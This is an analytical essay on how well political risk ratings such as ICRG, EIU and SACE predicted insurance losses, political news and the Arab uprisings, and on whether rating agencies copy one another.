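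A portfolio manager would also have trouble using such a warning. When a score drops by two points, the manager can't know whether a claim will follow 44 months later or the score will soon recover. If insurance costs 1% of the insured value a year, covering a $100 million project for those 44 months would cost about $3.7 million. The manager would have to pay similar sums for every country where the score fell and nothing happened.

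The same page says the ratings start to deteriorate 90 days before the mainstream media report major volatility. Bekaert and colleagues counted news by the year, so their data could not show a three-month lead either.

PRS Group also advertises that users of AI programs have projected ICRG composite scores one year ahead with 90% accuracy. The firm does not say how close a projection must be to count as accurate. PRS's own list of the largest falls in June 2026 suggests that few composite scores move much in a year, so someone who assumed no change would have come close for nearly every country. Even an accurate projection of a score does not show whether the score predicts losses well.

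### Predicting a year's bad news

Bekaert and colleagues also tested how well a country's ICRG political score predicted its share of alarming political news the following year, using a larger group of 43 countries between 1987 and 2011. Unlike the claims study, this one includes quiet years as well as bad ones. They ran a regression, which fits the best straight line between two quantities. The predictor was the logarithm of the American score minus the logarithm of the country's score, so a larger difference meant a riskier country.

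They sorted the news into three groups: government actions, such as seizures and broken contracts; company-specific risks, such as attacks on staff and damage to operations; and country-specific risks, such as unrest and war. The table gives the adjusted R² for each group, which is the share of the variation in the news that the ratings account for, with a small penalty for each extra predictor.

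| News category | 1 year ahead | 3 years ahead | 5 years ahead | 1 year ahead, corrected for autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government actions | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Company-specific risks | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Country-specific risks | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Ratings account for between a fifth and a third of the variation in the following year's news, and they remain informative five years later. For news of unrest and war, they account for 34% of the variation one year ahead and 24% five years ahead. Because this share falls so slowly, the ratings must mostly reflect something that hardly changes in five years.

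The last column shows what happens after a correction for autocorrelation, the tendency of one year's value to resemble the value of the year before. Without the correction, every alarming year of one long insurgency counts as a separate success for the rating. The authors used a standard remedy, the Cochrane-Orcutt procedure, which starts from the ordinary regression:

news(t) = a + b × gap(t − 1) + u(t)

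Here t is the year, b is the effect of the rating gap and u is the error, the part of the news that the rating fails to predict. The procedure first estimates ρ, the fraction of one year's error that carries over into the next. It then subtracts ρ times the previous year's value from both sides:

news(t) − ρ × news(t − 1) = a(1 − ρ) + b × [gap(t − 1) − ρ × gap(t − 2)] + e(t)

The remaining error, e, is the part that is new each year.

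The correction removes most of the permanent difference between countries but keeps a sudden change in full. Suppose, for example, that ρ is 0.9 and the news measure is 20 every year in country A and 4 every year in country B. After the subtraction, A has 20 − 18 = 2 and B has 4 − 3.6 = 0.4, so the gap between them shrinks from 16 to 1.6. If a coup in B then raises its measure to 14 for a year, the corrected value is 14 − 3.6 = 10.4, which is still 10 points above B's value in a quiet year.

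This explains the fall in R². The uncorrected figures are the share of all variation in political news that the ratings explain, and much of that variation comes from lasting differences between countries, such as the one between A and B. The corrected figures exclude those differences, and the ratings explain 1% to 5% of what remains, which is mainly year-to-year change. The uncorrected results are therefore relevant to choosing between countries, and the corrected ones to judging when a country has become riskier.

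The relationship is probably real but weak. The coefficients stayed statistically significant because even a weak relationship can be significant in a large sample. Forty-three countries over 25 years give at most 1,075 observations. With 1,000 observations, a predictor that accounts for only 1% of the variation will be about three standard errors from zero, which is significant by the usual rules. The coefficient for government actions fell from 2.76 to 1.03 and its standard error rose from 0.16 to 0.33, so it went from about 17 standard errors above zero to about 3.

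The corrected coefficients are also smaller, by 55% for country-specific risks and by 67% for company-specific ones. The paper reports that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of political risk is associated with a change in bad news of about half the gap between its own 25th and 75th percentiles. That is roughly what the uncorrected correlations of 0.46 to 0.58 would produce. If the same arithmetic holds for the corrected coefficients, the change would be about a fifth to a quarter of that gap.

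The study covers only the 43 countries with the dollar bond data needed for its main analysis, which leaves out many of the poorest and most violent countries. Including them would probably raise the uncorrected figures, since those countries have bad scores and bad news year after year. The regressions also contain no separate measure of economic conditions. Because the political score overlaps heavily with the economic one, part of its predictive success may reflect poverty or unemployment, which a bank could look up for free.

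The authors also checked whether some of the ICRG's twelve components predict trouble better than others. When they replaced the overall score with four groups of components, covering institutions, conflict, democracy and government actions, the adjusted R² fell for every category of news. Taking out one component at a time and entering it separately made little difference. They conclude that the overall score is a good summary. The results could also mean that analysts who think badly of a country tend to mark it down on everything, so the components contain less separate information than one would expect from their labels. According to Bekaert and colleagues, the investment profile, which covers expropriation, has the highest correlation with the economic rating of the twelve, at 0.75.

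### Insurance contracts that nobody has used to test ratings

The 2014 claims study lacked policies that never led to a claim, but the 5,000 OPIC contracts that Arel-Bundock and colleagues published in 2020 include them. They used the contracts to check whether losses follow the patterns that existing theories of political risk predict, not to estimate cause and effect precisely. No published study appears to have compared a commercial rating with these contracts, although the data could show whether badly rated countries suffer more losses later. The article has only 16 citations in Scopus.

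The PRS Group doesn't seem to have newer evidence about losses either. Besides the 44-month figure, its 2026 list has four findings, which concern governments' borrowing costs, bond spreads, the use of ICRG data in court and companies' decisions about where to do research, not investors' losses.

The missing test would compare claims per 100 contracts at each score level to see whether low-rated countries cost insurers more. Repeating the comparison using only changes within each country over time, as Mueller did for the Fragile States Index, would show whether a fall in a country's rating helps predict claims.

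The results would still be uncertain. The ICRG scores start in 1984, so more than twenty years of contracts would drop out. OPIC received nearly 300 claims from 1970 to about 2014, roughly six for every 100 contracts it had issued since 1961, but many came from the same countries. Only 20 countries in the 2014 study had both a claim and an ICRG score. OPIC also chose which projects to insure. If it turned down the riskiest applicants in badly rated countries, those countries would look safer than they were.

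Private insurers have long had better data. In *Political Risk Reinsurance Pricing*, Alwis, Kremerman and colleagues pooled more than 15,000 records from ten insurers and public agencies, including AIG, Coface, OPIC and the World Bank's insurance agency. The records cover 180 countries, with losses from 1966 to 2004. The team worked for Willis Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers. They calculated a default rate for each type of cover by dividing the number of claims by the number of policies. They also set out a method for producing a table of expected rates by country credit grade and length of cover. An insurer could use such a table to turn a grade directly into a premium. The paper leaves out the rates because they are confidential.

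The paper does include a simulated example that shows why a short record of losses can mislead. In 50,000 simulations of a portfolio spread over 130 countries for one type of cover, the average loss was €10.9 million, but the loss was €2.4 million or less in half of the simulations and €232.6 million in the worst. The average number of claims was between five and six, the median was two and the maximum was 94. An insurer with a useless rating system could easily have several years with few claims before a regional crisis brought dozens at once, and a researcher who tested the system during those years couldn't tell it from a good one. According to the paper, Argentina's crisis in 2001 led several reinsurers to cut back or abandon their political risk cover. Willis later became part of Willis Towers Watson, which did adjust its ratings based on past claims and losses, although outsiders can't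 check how well the new ones fit.

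## Did the ratings warn of the Arab uprisings and other sudden crises?

The Arab uprisings began on 17 December 2010, when a young Tunisian named Mohamed Bouazizi set himself on fire. Protests spread, and President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali lost power in mid-January after 23 years in office. Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, lost power on 11 February 2011. Revolts followed in Libya, Bahrain, Yemen and Syria, and those in Libya and Syria became civil wars.

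Foreign companies had good reason to want a warning of the Arab uprisings. Libya's economy shrank by about 60% in 2011, and European members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, imported about 15 million tonnes of Libyan oil that year, down from 57 million in 2010. These figures come from Sottilotta's doctoral thesis, *Concept and Measurement of Political Risk*, which compares how five rating systems had graded the region beforehand. Ratings that predict trouble weakly on average, as the tests on claims and news suggest they do, can still miss an event of this size.

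### Tunisia and Egypt in the rankings

Three of the five systems, those of the PRS Group, the EIU and SACE (Italy's export credit agency), ranked countries from most to least risky. The percentages in the table show how far down each list a country appeared.

| Rater | Date of ranking | Countries ranked | Tunisia | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRS Group | October 2010 | 140 | 93rd (66%) | 32nd (23%) |
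| SACE | 2008 | 209 | 109th (52%) | 62nd (30%) |
| EIU | 2009–10 | 165 | 134th (81%) | 106th (64%) |

PRS, SACE and the EIU all ranked Tunisia in the safer half of the world. PRS partly succeeded with Egypt, which it ranked in the riskiest quarter two months before the protests began. SACE also succeeded, to a lesser extent, with a ranking that was already two years old. The EIU did worse than a random ranking, which would on average have put each country about halfway down.

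The other two systems, from the OECD and Belgium's export credit agency, ONDD, grade countries, with 7 the riskiest. In 2010, the OECD gave a 7 to only one autocracy in the Middle East and North Africa, Yemen. ONDD gave Egypt, Tunisia and Syria a 4 for war risk, the same grade as Malta, New Zealand and the Philippines.

Sottilotta points out that none of the countries about to see dramatic change was among the fifteen riskiest on the PRS, SACE or EIU lists. This is a harsh test, because fifteen places leave little room for countries that are in danger but not yet at war. Egypt was in the riskiest quarter of the PRS list, but Tunisia was two-thirds of the way down.

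The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) also ranked Tunisia as more stable than Italy, France and the United Kingdom. The full ranking appears in *Social protest likely to topple governments as economies founder* (2009), a press release for its report on unrest after the financial crisis. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the most vulnerable, France scored 5.3, Italy 5.0, and Britain and Tunisia 4.6 each. Britain ranked two places more vulnerable than Tunisia, so the difference between their scores was lost in rounding. The gap with France was larger, as was the gap with Saudi Arabia, which scored 6.1 but had no uprising on the scale of Tunisia's.

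### Why the EIU thought autocracies were safe

The EIU's method explains much of its error. It averaged a score for underlying vulnerability and a score for economic distress. The vulnerability score had twelve indicators worth up to 26 points in all, and two concerned the type of government. A "flawed" democracy or a hybrid regime, which mixes democratic and authoritarian features, received two points, plus four more if factions dominated its politics. Full democracies and outright autocracies received none.

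An autocracy like Tunisia or Egypt therefore avoided up to six of the 26 points. If the EIU scaled the points in proportion, those six were worth about 2.3 on the vulnerability score and half that, about 1.15, on the overall index. Adding them would have raised Egypt from 5.4 to about 6.6, well inside the EIU's high-risk group, and Tunisia from 4.6 to about 5.8, on the edge of that group.

The EIU's report, which an activist website reproduced as Gipfelsoli's *Governments under pressure* (2009), justifies this choice by arguing that authoritarian states have historically been even less prone to instability than full democracies, and that regimes in between are the most at risk. Llewellyn Howell and Chaddick, who tested ratings against investors' losses in 1994, had criticised *The Economist*'s older model for assuming the opposite, that authoritarian rule makes a country unstable. The EIU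 seems to have taken their advice in the newer index, but the older assumption would at least have raised the risk scores of Tunisia under Ben Ali and Egypt under Mubarak.

The historical pattern may be correct and still mislead, because a dictatorship can look calm for decades and then collapse within weeks. Sottilotta describes political risk as a tendency that observers can't see until an event occurs, and recalls Jimmy Carter praising Iran as "an island of stability" at the end of 1977. The Shah fell a little over a year later. Years without a revolt are some evidence that a regime is strong, but much weaker evidence of what would happen once people stopped being afraid of it.

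Raters have since disagreed about which types of regime are riskiest. Sottilotta found that ONDD's war-risk grades for 2012 were worst for authoritarian countries, better for hybrid ones and best for democracies, after controlling for the size of each economy, its region and its income from natural resources. This is nearly the reverse of the EIU's scoring. However, the grades only reflect an insurer's judgment after the uprisings, not how often each type of regime falls.

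According to Sottilotta, none of the five systems seemed to allow for revolt spreading between countries. The EIU did so in a limited way, though, by adding up to two points if a country's neighbours were vulnerable. But it measured the neighbours' lasting weaknesses, not whether they were having a revolution, so Ben Ali's fall would have barely changed Egypt's or Libya's score. Autocracies avoided the points for regime type, so a country surrounded by them also appeared to be in a safer neighbourhood.

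### What happened in the countries ranked as risky

Forecasters who failed to foresee two revolutions may still have given correct warnings elsewhere. The EIU's forecast is unusually easy to check because its press release gave a period and a threshold. The EIU expected unrest to topple governments "over the next two years" and put 95 of the 165 countries at high or very high risk.

By a rough count, coups or popular revolts drove five leaders from office between late March 2009 and late March 2011, in Honduras (ranked 51st), Niger (19th), Kyrgyzstan (33rd), Tunisia (134th) and Egypt (105th in the press release). Three of the five countries were in the group of 95, a rate of 3.2%. The other two were among the 70 that the EIU considered to be at moderate or low risk, a rate of 2.9%. Overthrows were therefore almost as common in the lower-risk group as in the group of 95.

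The EIU does slightly better when judged on its full ranking instead of the two groups. The area under the ROC curve is about 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, but with only five events, luck could easily account for the difference. Counting borderline cases would also change the result. Including Madagascar, ranked 122nd, would hurt the EIU's record, but its president fell three days before the press release came out. Including Guinea, ranked 19th, would help. An aide shot Guinea's military ruler in December 2009, and he never returned to power.

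The EIU was predicting unrest that seriously threatened a government, whether or not the government fell, and it did better by that wider standard. The press release put Moldova in the very-high-risk group, and protesters stormed the country's parliament less than three weeks later. Thailand, ranked 38th, had months of deadly street fighting in 2010. But the EIU's warning covered 58% of the world, so it would have been right about a good deal of unrest by chance.

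In October 2010, PRS ranked Sudan the fourth-riskiest country and Côte d'Ivoire the fifth. A disputed presidential election in Côte d'Ivoire the following month led to a war that killed about 3,000 people and ended in April 2011 with the capture of President Laurent Gbagbo. In Sudan, a new war broke out in the border regions in June 2011, and the south became independent in July.

Among those fifteen countries, only Côte d'Ivoire's leader, Gbagbo, was overthrown within a year of the ranking. Among the other 125, the leaders of Tunisia, Egypt and Libya were overthrown. The rate at the top of the PRS list was therefore 6.7%, nearly three times the 2.4% among the rest, but the comparison depends on a single event in the top group. Côte d'Ivoire had also been divided since a civil war in 2002, so clients could have known it was unstable without the rating.

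### Scores that fell after the revolts began

Raters reacted quickly once protests began. PRS's score for Tunisia fell sharply between October 2010 and January 2011, while Egypt's hardly moved. Ben Ali had lost power in Tunisia by the middle of January, but PRS may have set Egypt's score for that month before mass protests began in Cairo on the 25th.

*Institutional Investor*'s twice-yearly credit survey shows the same sequence. The edition based on analysts' estimates from the end of 2010 left the ratings of Egypt and Libya almost unchanged, with Libya rated the better credit risk. In late February, after Mubarak had gone, the magazine ran a snap poll of economists and risk analysts. Egypt's rating fell from 51.1 to 37.4 out of 100 and Libya's from 54.6 to 40.0.

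The rating measures whether a government will repay its debts, so neither the old nor the new score was a forecast of revolution. Euromoney's *Country risk March 2011* (2011) quotes an economist who pointed out that Egypt's foreign debt was only about 20% of GDP when the crisis began. Egypt went on to pay what it owed, so a creditor who sold its bonds because of the snap poll would have been guarding against a default that didn't happen.

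In the same poll, a majority of respondents thought regime change somewhat or highly likely within two to three years in eight of fifteen countries in the region, with Yemen and Libya the most likely. Both regimes fell. Apart from Tunisia and Egypt, no other regime in the region fell in that time, so at least four of the eight warnings were false alarms. The poll took place about two months after the regular survey, which had left its ratings for Egypt and Libya almost unchanged.

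Euromoney's expert panel also changed its ratings after the event. According to Mortimer, in *Egypt’s finances will weather the storm*, Egypt fell 23 places, Yemen 25 and Tunisia 12, but the turmoil in Libya had not much changed the experts' opinion of it. In the March scores for political stability, out of 10, Egypt had the region's worst mark at 1.9. Libya still had 4.5, higher than Algeria or Syria, and Bahrain had 5.5, although soldiers and protesters had clashed in its capital and the government had imposed martial law there. The broker Aon moved Bahrain, Egypt, Libya, Syria and Tunisia, among other countries, to a higher risk level the following year (Insurance Journal, 2012).

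### Forecasting the next revolt

The weeks between Ben Ali's fall and Mubarak's were a second chance for analysts, since they now knew that a revolt could succeed and could spread. PRS Group's *Political Contagion Threat in the MENA Region*, written while Mubarak was still in office, sorted the neighbours by risk:

| PRS's assessment | Countries | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Algeria, Morocco, Iran | Protests, but all three rulers stayed in power |
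| Moderate risk | Libya, Kuwait, Syria | Civil wars in Libya and Syria; Kuwait's prime minister resigned |
| Could go either way | Jordan, Yemen | Yemen's president gave up power; Jordan's king kept his throne |
| Low risk | Israel, Oman, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | Protests in Oman and smaller ones in Saudi Arabia; no overthrow |

Bahrain isn't on PRS's list, but the text describes every Gulf monarchy except Kuwait as being at much lower risk of a popular rebellion. Mass protests began in Bahrain in mid-February, and its king put them down with the help of Saudi troops.

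PRS sensibly judged whether people would revolt separately from whether the regime would fall. It expected Morocco's king to survive an uprising and thought a second Iranian revolution unlikely, and both judgments held up. On Syria, PRS argued that Egyptians had rebelled because their government had raised hopes of democracy and then disappointed them, whereas Bashar al-Assad had never raised such hopes. This theory fitted the two revolutions that had already happened but failed in Syria, the next serious case.

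Other firms did better at this stage. One chapter of *Seismic Shift* (Laipson, Cincotta and colleagues, 2011), a report by the Stimson Center, an American think tank, is based on interviews with British and American risk firms. After Tunisia's uprising, several of these firms looked for countries with high inequality, an uncertain succession and elections due soon. They picked out Egypt, Jordan, Syria, Yemen and Bahrain, and all but Jordan then had major uprisings. The firms described their record from memory, after they knew the outcome, so their account may be more favorable than documents from the time would be.

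The interviews also suggest why few of them had been watching Tunisia. Clients decide what analysts study, and Tunisia was a small market that mattered more to French and Italian investors than to clients in London and New York. The firms mainly followed governments, elites and terrorist groups, so some were reading jihadi websites while young Tunisians organised elsewhere. One firm had said flatly that Mubarak's son would never succeed him, and a company with investments in the region had examined what might follow both Mubarak and Ben Ali. Other analysts saw the regimes' weaknesses but hesitated to keep repeating them to clients because, as one of them said, "We did not want to cry wolf."

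Some people outside the industry came closer to predicting the uprisings. Laipson and colleagues quote two warnings about Tunisia. Human Rights Watch wrote in May 2010 that the country was "coming apart at the seams", and a 2009 working paper by Kristina Kausch raised the possibility of a popular uprising. In July 2010 a correspondent of *The Economist*, the EIU's sister publication, wrote that people in Egypt were expecting a "seismic shift". These warnings are easy to find only because the revolutions happened, and nobody has counted similar warnings about countries that had no uprising.

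Risk firms could be confident even as the evidence was changing. Brookings' *Libya's Startling Failure*, a commentary from late February 2011, quotes the EIU as seeing "little immediate threat to the ruling elite" in Libya a month earlier, when Tunisia's president had already fallen.

### Would better indicators have helped?

Kaphahn and Brennan (2017) argue in *Reassessing the risk conditions for political instability* that existing indices missed the Arab uprisings because they concentrated on violence and changes in the political system and neglected social and economic conditions. From case studies of Tunisia and Egypt, they conclude that the main causes were inequality, poverty, youth unemployment and a growing young population, along with an independent army in Egypt.

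That criticism fits some indices better than others. The ICRG gives 12 of its 100 political points to unemployment, consumer confidence and poverty, and the EIU included inequality, unemployment and income per person. Both still placed Tunisia among the safer countries. A study of two countries that had revolutions can't show how many others had the same conditions without a revolution. Laipson and colleagues note that the economic and social data might have led analysts to Jordan or Syria before North Africa.

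*The Economist* built an index of unrest for the Arab world after the revolts had started, when it already knew which countries to look for. It gave 35% of the weight to the share of people under 25 and 15% each to the government's years in power, corruption and lack of democracy. The remaining 20% went to income, censorship and the number of young people. Yemen, Libya, Egypt, Syria and Iraq ranked highest, but the *New Statesman* remarked that Tunisia, where the revolts began, looked out of place in the ranking. This suggests that a different choice of indicators would probably not have been enough to pick out Tunisia in 2010.

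### Brazil, Peru and Argentina

Researchers had tested the ICRG against sudden crises before the Arab revolts. In *Not Everything that Counts Can be Counted*, Linder and Santiso (2003) found mixed results when they examined whether it had shown worsening trends and underlying weaknesses before three crises in Latin America. Brazil had to let its currency fall in January 1999. In Peru, a bribery scandal brought down President Alberto Fujimori in 2000. Argentina's economy collapsed in December 2001, and the government defaulted on its debts.

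Only Peru's crisis was mainly political. Those in Brazil and Argentina test the ICRG's financial and economic scores at least as much as its political score, so predicting them would not show that PRS's analysts can foresee the fall of a government. All three countries were also chosen because they had crises, so the study leaves out false alarms. It is most useful as a caution against judging the ICRG by the Arab uprisings alone, since the ICRG's record was mixed across three crises in one region over three years.

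### Russia, Bangladesh and Iran

For more recent crises, governments' credit ratings are the easiest to check because they are public and dated, while firms sell their detailed political scores to subscribers. Credit ratings measure one kind of country risk, the chance that a government will not repay its debts, but politics can cause a default.

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Moody's, S&P and Fitch all rated Russia's government debt as investment grade, the category for safer borrowers. By 3 March all three had cut it to junk. Russia had little debt and large reserves, so the high ratings made financial sense in peacetime. But American officials had been warning publicly for weeks that Russia might invade, which makes this miss harder to excuse than Tunisia's. Russia defaulted on foreign debt in June, after Western governments froze much of its reserves and blocked its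 payments.

Bangladesh's ratings did fall before its government fell in 2024. Fitch downgraded the country in May and S&P on 30 July, six days before Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled a mass uprising. The protests had already turned deadly when S&P acted. Both agencies were mainly concerned about the country's shrinking foreign currency reserves, whereas the students who started the protests were angry about quotas for government jobs. A bank that reduced its lending after Fitch's downgrade would have benefited, but largely because two different problems happened to occur in the same summer.

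PRS's claim about Iran is harder to judge. PRS says that one part of the country's external conflict score fell for three months before the first strikes in February 2026. The ICRG's political score has 22 separately scored parts (three in each of the five largest components, plus the seven others), or 3,080 across 140 countries. If only 1% of them fell over a given three months, about 30 would look like warnings. Iran's conflict score was an obvious one to watch, so the fall may well have been meaningful, but PRS would have a much better case if it had published the warning in January.

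### The defence from small probabilities

Many analysts argued in 2011 that nobody could have predicted the uprisings. Insurance Journal's *Arab Political Shocks Demand Risk Rating Rethink* (2011) quotes Nigel Inkster of the International Institute for Strategic Studies as saying that predicting such events is "simply not possible" and that consultants should instead ask clients to think through several possible futures. Elizabeth Stephens, of the insurance broker Jardine Lloyd Thompson, said that local grievances don't often lead to regime change. IRMI's *How Political Change in the Middle East and North Africa*, an article for insurance professionals, says that very few people would have expected the trouble to start in Tunisia.

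Revolutions are rare, so a careful forecaster should have given Tunisia a small chance of one in 2011, perhaps 2%. The revolution doesn't prove such a forecast wrong, because events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. A forecaster who was never surprised by countries rated as safe would be overstating the danger in most of them.

A revolution counts slightly against a forecast that gave it a low probability. If one firm had put the chance at 2% and another at 10%, the revolution should shift a client's confidence toward the second firm, which gave it five times the probability. But a firm that said 10% for every country would gain the same credit, and would lose it in all the countries where nothing happened. Only a long list of forecasts can show whether a firm has good judgment or routinely overstates the risk.

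Such a list can be tested even when every probability on it is small. If a firm gives each of 100 countries a 1% chance of an overthrow in the coming year, it should expect about one overthrow. The chance of three or more is about 8% if the events are independent, so three in a year would be a reason to doubt the probabilities. The test is weaker for a year like 2011, when the events were plainly not independent because Egyptians and Libyans had watched Ben Ali fall.

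The rarity of revolutions is a good defence of the ratings for Tunisia, since little in the public record before December 2010 distinguished that country from a dozen other calm dictatorships. It is a weaker defence for Libya, because uprisings can spread between neighbouring countries. By late January 2011, Tunisia's ruler had fallen and Egyptians were in the streets, so a reasonable estimate of the probability of an uprising in Libya should have been much higher than in the autumn. An analyst who still saw little immediate threat to Gaddafi could not justify that view by saying that revolutions are rare.

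More importantly, the raters gave no probabilities for these countries. A firm that ranked Tunisia 93rd or 134th can say afterwards that it meant a small chance, not zero, and nobody can prove otherwise. The omission was a choice, since in the same press release that ranked 165 countries, the Economist Intelligence Unit gave a 60% chance that the world economy would stabilise, 30% that it would fall into depression and 10% that the dollar would collapse.

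Stated probabilities would also have helped the analysts who were afraid of raising false alarms. An analyst who tells a client that Mubarak's regime is about to collapse looks foolish if the year passes quietly, but one who puts the chance at 10% a year can repeat the warning annually, expecting nothing to happen nine times out of ten. The client can then decide how much insurance or evacuation planning that risk justifies.

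## Do rating firms and expert panels copy one another?

In 2010, the PRS Group, the EIU and Italy's export credit agency all ranked Tunisia in the safer half of the world. A bank that checked all three had more reason to be reassured if each team had studied Tunisia separately. If two of them had adjusted their rankings after seeing the third's, the three rankings would have given the bank little more information than one.

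Raters herd when they move their judgments toward those of other raters instead of relying on their own evidence. Matousek and Stewart (2015), in *Is there a lead-lag relationship for country ratings?*, borrow two motives for herding from research on fund managers. A rater may think that a rival knows more, or may want to hide its own lack of skill, which is easier when its ratings resemble those of others.

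### Telling herding from agreement

Raters who see the same facts can agree without copying one another. Matousek and Stewart call this spurious herding, in which people with similar training receive the same signals and make similar decisions, either at the same time or slightly apart.

The short delay can easily mislead a researcher. Suppose a government publishes terrible budget figures on 1 March, one agency's committee meets on 10 March and another's meets on 10 April. In the monthly data the second agency follows the first, although neither has looked at the other. A proper test asks whether one rater's changes still predict another's once the calculation includes the facts that both could see:

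change in A's score (this month) = a + b × change in B's score (last month) + c × change in public facts (last month) + error

If b is clearly above zero, A tends to follow B for some reason other than those facts. This doesn't prove copying, because B may have learned something privately in February that A learned independently in March.

The organiser of an expert panel can run a cleaner test by controlling which experts see the panel's average. Suppose 100 experts score a country and the average is 50. The organiser shows that average to a randomly chosen half, then asks everyone to score again. If experts who began at 70 drop to 62 after seeing the average, while those who began at 70 and did not see it drop to 69, seeing the average accounts for seven points of the eight-point drop.

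An expert on Brazil who also has to score Niger will probably score Niger better by relying on the rest of the panel. But anyone who averages 100 such scores as if they were separate judgments will overestimate how reliable the average is.

### How much a few public figures explain

Cosset and Roy (1991), in *The Determinants of Country Risk Ratings*, tried to reproduce the *Euromoney* and *Institutional Investor* scores from economic and political variables. Countries with higher incomes per person and higher investment rates had better ratings, and highly ranked countries had less debt. A few public statistics reproduced much of both magazines' scores, about equally well for each. *The Determinants of Country Risk Analysis*, a later study of 61 countries, found similar results with seven measures of risk, and that political risk had a significant influence on the ratings.

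Two magazines whose scores both track income and debt will agree even if their panels never communicate. Any evidence of copying would therefore be in the part of the scores that income and debt don't explain. If both magazines scored a country ten points higher than its income and debt would predict, and did the same for many other countries, then either one panel was influencing the other or both knew something that income and debt don't capture.

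Credit ratings of governments agree even more closely. *Shadow Sovereign Ratings For Unrated Developing Countries* (Ratha, De and Mohapatra, 2007) found correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 among the ratings of Moody's, S&P and Fitch in December 2006. But *Variations in Sovereign Credit Quality Assessments across Rating Agencies* (Hill, Brooks and Faff, 2009) found that the three often disagreed across 129 countries between 1990 and 2006, usually by one or two notches (steps on the scale, such as from AA to AA−).

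Both results can be true because ratings vary so widely across governments. If each agency's ratings have a standard deviation of 4.5 notches, and the gap between two agencies' ratings has a standard deviation of one notch, the correlation is 1 − 1²/(2 × 4.5²), or about 0.975. Most of that correlation comes from obvious differences between countries, such as Germany being a safer borrower than Ecuador. Hill and colleagues also found that the agencies gave different weights to several variables, which would be odd if one were simply copying another.

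### Who moves first among the credit rating agencies

When one agency changes a government's rating, the others typically make a similar change later, according to Ratha and colleagues. Matousek and Stewart tested this pattern country by country, using monthly ratings of 35 governments on a 20-point scale. For each pair of agencies, they estimated whether one agency's change helped predict the other's change the next month, after allowing for the second agency's own previous change.

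When they pooled all the countries, every agency appeared to follow every other. Separate estimates for each country gave a more varied picture:

| Pair | Countries tested | First agency followed second | Second agency followed first | Each followed the other | Countries with any following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitch and Moody's | 24 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 (33%) |
| Fitch and S&P | 28 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 14 (50%) |
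| Moody's and S&P | 23 | 11 | 2 | 3 | 16 (70%) |

Of the 150 estimates behind the table, 43 show one agency significantly following another, while chance alone would have produced about four. None shows an agency significantly moving against another's previous change.

S&P led most often. It led both rivals in Ecuador, Ireland, Jamaica and Portugal, while Fitch led both in Iceland and Russia, and Moody's led both in Cyprus. Matousek and Stewart conclude that the agencies seem to rate most countries independently, but this fits the pair of Fitch and Moody's much better than the pair of Moody's and S&P.

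They also compared the periods before and after June 2007, when the financial crisis was beginning, for the few countries with enough data. Moody's began to follow S&P in Cyprus, Ireland, Lithuania and Portugal, where it had not significantly done so before. They read this as deliberate herding by an agency under heavier public scrutiny. But the crisis also brought months of bad news about these countries, and Moody's would have shown the same pattern if it had reacted to each piece of news a month later than S&P. The equations include no economic data, so the equations can't separate the two explanations.

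Hu, Kiesel and colleagues (2005), in *Judgmental Versus Quantitative Credit Risk Measures for Sovereigns*, came closer to accounting for the shared facts. They compared S&P's ratings with a large bank's internal ratings and with grades from their own statistical model, fitted to defaults between 1981 and 1998 using debt, reserves, inflation, growth and a few other variables. They grouped countries with the same rating in one system, ranked each group by a second system, and checked where in the ranking the next year's downgrades fell. If the second system added no information, its worst-ranked fifth should have included about a fifth of the downgrades.

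| Downgrades by | Second system | Downgrades | Expected in worst fifth | Found in worst fifth | Probability by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | Model | 17 | 3.4 | 8 | 1.1% |
| Bank | Model | 55 | 11 | 26 | under 0.1% |
| Bank | S&P | 55 | 11 | 17 | 3.7% |
| S&P | Bank | 17 | 3.4 | 5 | 24% |

The model's success shows that both S&P and the bank were slow to act on public figures. Two raters that react slowly to the same figures will often seem to follow each other, which is a serious problem for any study that leaves the figures out. S&P's ratings helped to predict the bank's downgrades even when the calculation included the model's grades, but the bank's ratings did little to predict S&P's. One would expect this if the bank's analysts consulted S&P. According to the paper's introduction, neither judgmental system could predict the other, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

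Hu and colleagues point out that letter grades can create such a pattern on their own. Suppose both raters see a country's true quality perfectly, but S&P's boundary between two grades is at 60 and the bank's is at 55. A country that slides from 65 to 50 over two years will lose its S&P grade first, so S&P's downgrade will predict the bank's without influencing it.

The agencies also have a commercial reason to wait for one another. Governments normally request and pay for their credit ratings, so an agency that lets a rival downgrade first avoids some of the client's anger. *First-mover disadvantage* (2020) examined the ratings of 102 governments from January 2000 to January 2019. It found that S&P usually moved first, and that each one-notch downgrade by S&P raised the probability that the government would cancel its rating contract by 2.4%.

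That incentive doesn't apply to political risk ratings, because investors and insurers pay for them, not the countries being rated. Political risk firms also can't follow a rival as quickly, because most of the detailed scores are available only to subscribers. Other differences point toward more herding. A credit analyst can start from debt and reserves, but someone judging an army's loyalty has much less to measure and more reason to ask what others think. The analysts who told Laipson and colleagues that they had not wanted to "cry wolf" about Arab regimes were afraid of standing alone, which is one of the motives for herding. So the credit studies make herding among political raters plausible, but their percentages don't apply to political ratings.

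The more direct evidence is limited. Kurtz and Schrank's draft, *Conceptualizing and Measuring Institutions*, cites work by Stephen Knack showing that many of the expert sources behind the World Bank's governance scores consult one another when setting their ratings, but the draft gives no examples.

### The halo effect

Raters can also make the same mistake without reading each other's work. Under the halo effect, a good impression of one quality tends to raise the marks for others, so a country's high income or recent growth can make its courts and ministries look better than they are. The raters would then agree with one another but all be wrong in the same direction.

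The most detailed debate about whether raters copy one another concerns the Worldwide Governance Indicators, which Daniel Kaufmann, Aart Kraay and Massimo Mastruzzi built at the World Bank. The 2005 edition combined 31 sources into six scores for each country, on subjects such as government effectiveness and the rule of law. Seven of the sources were commercial risk raters, including Political Risk Services, the EIU and BERI. Much of the dispute therefore applies to those firms too.

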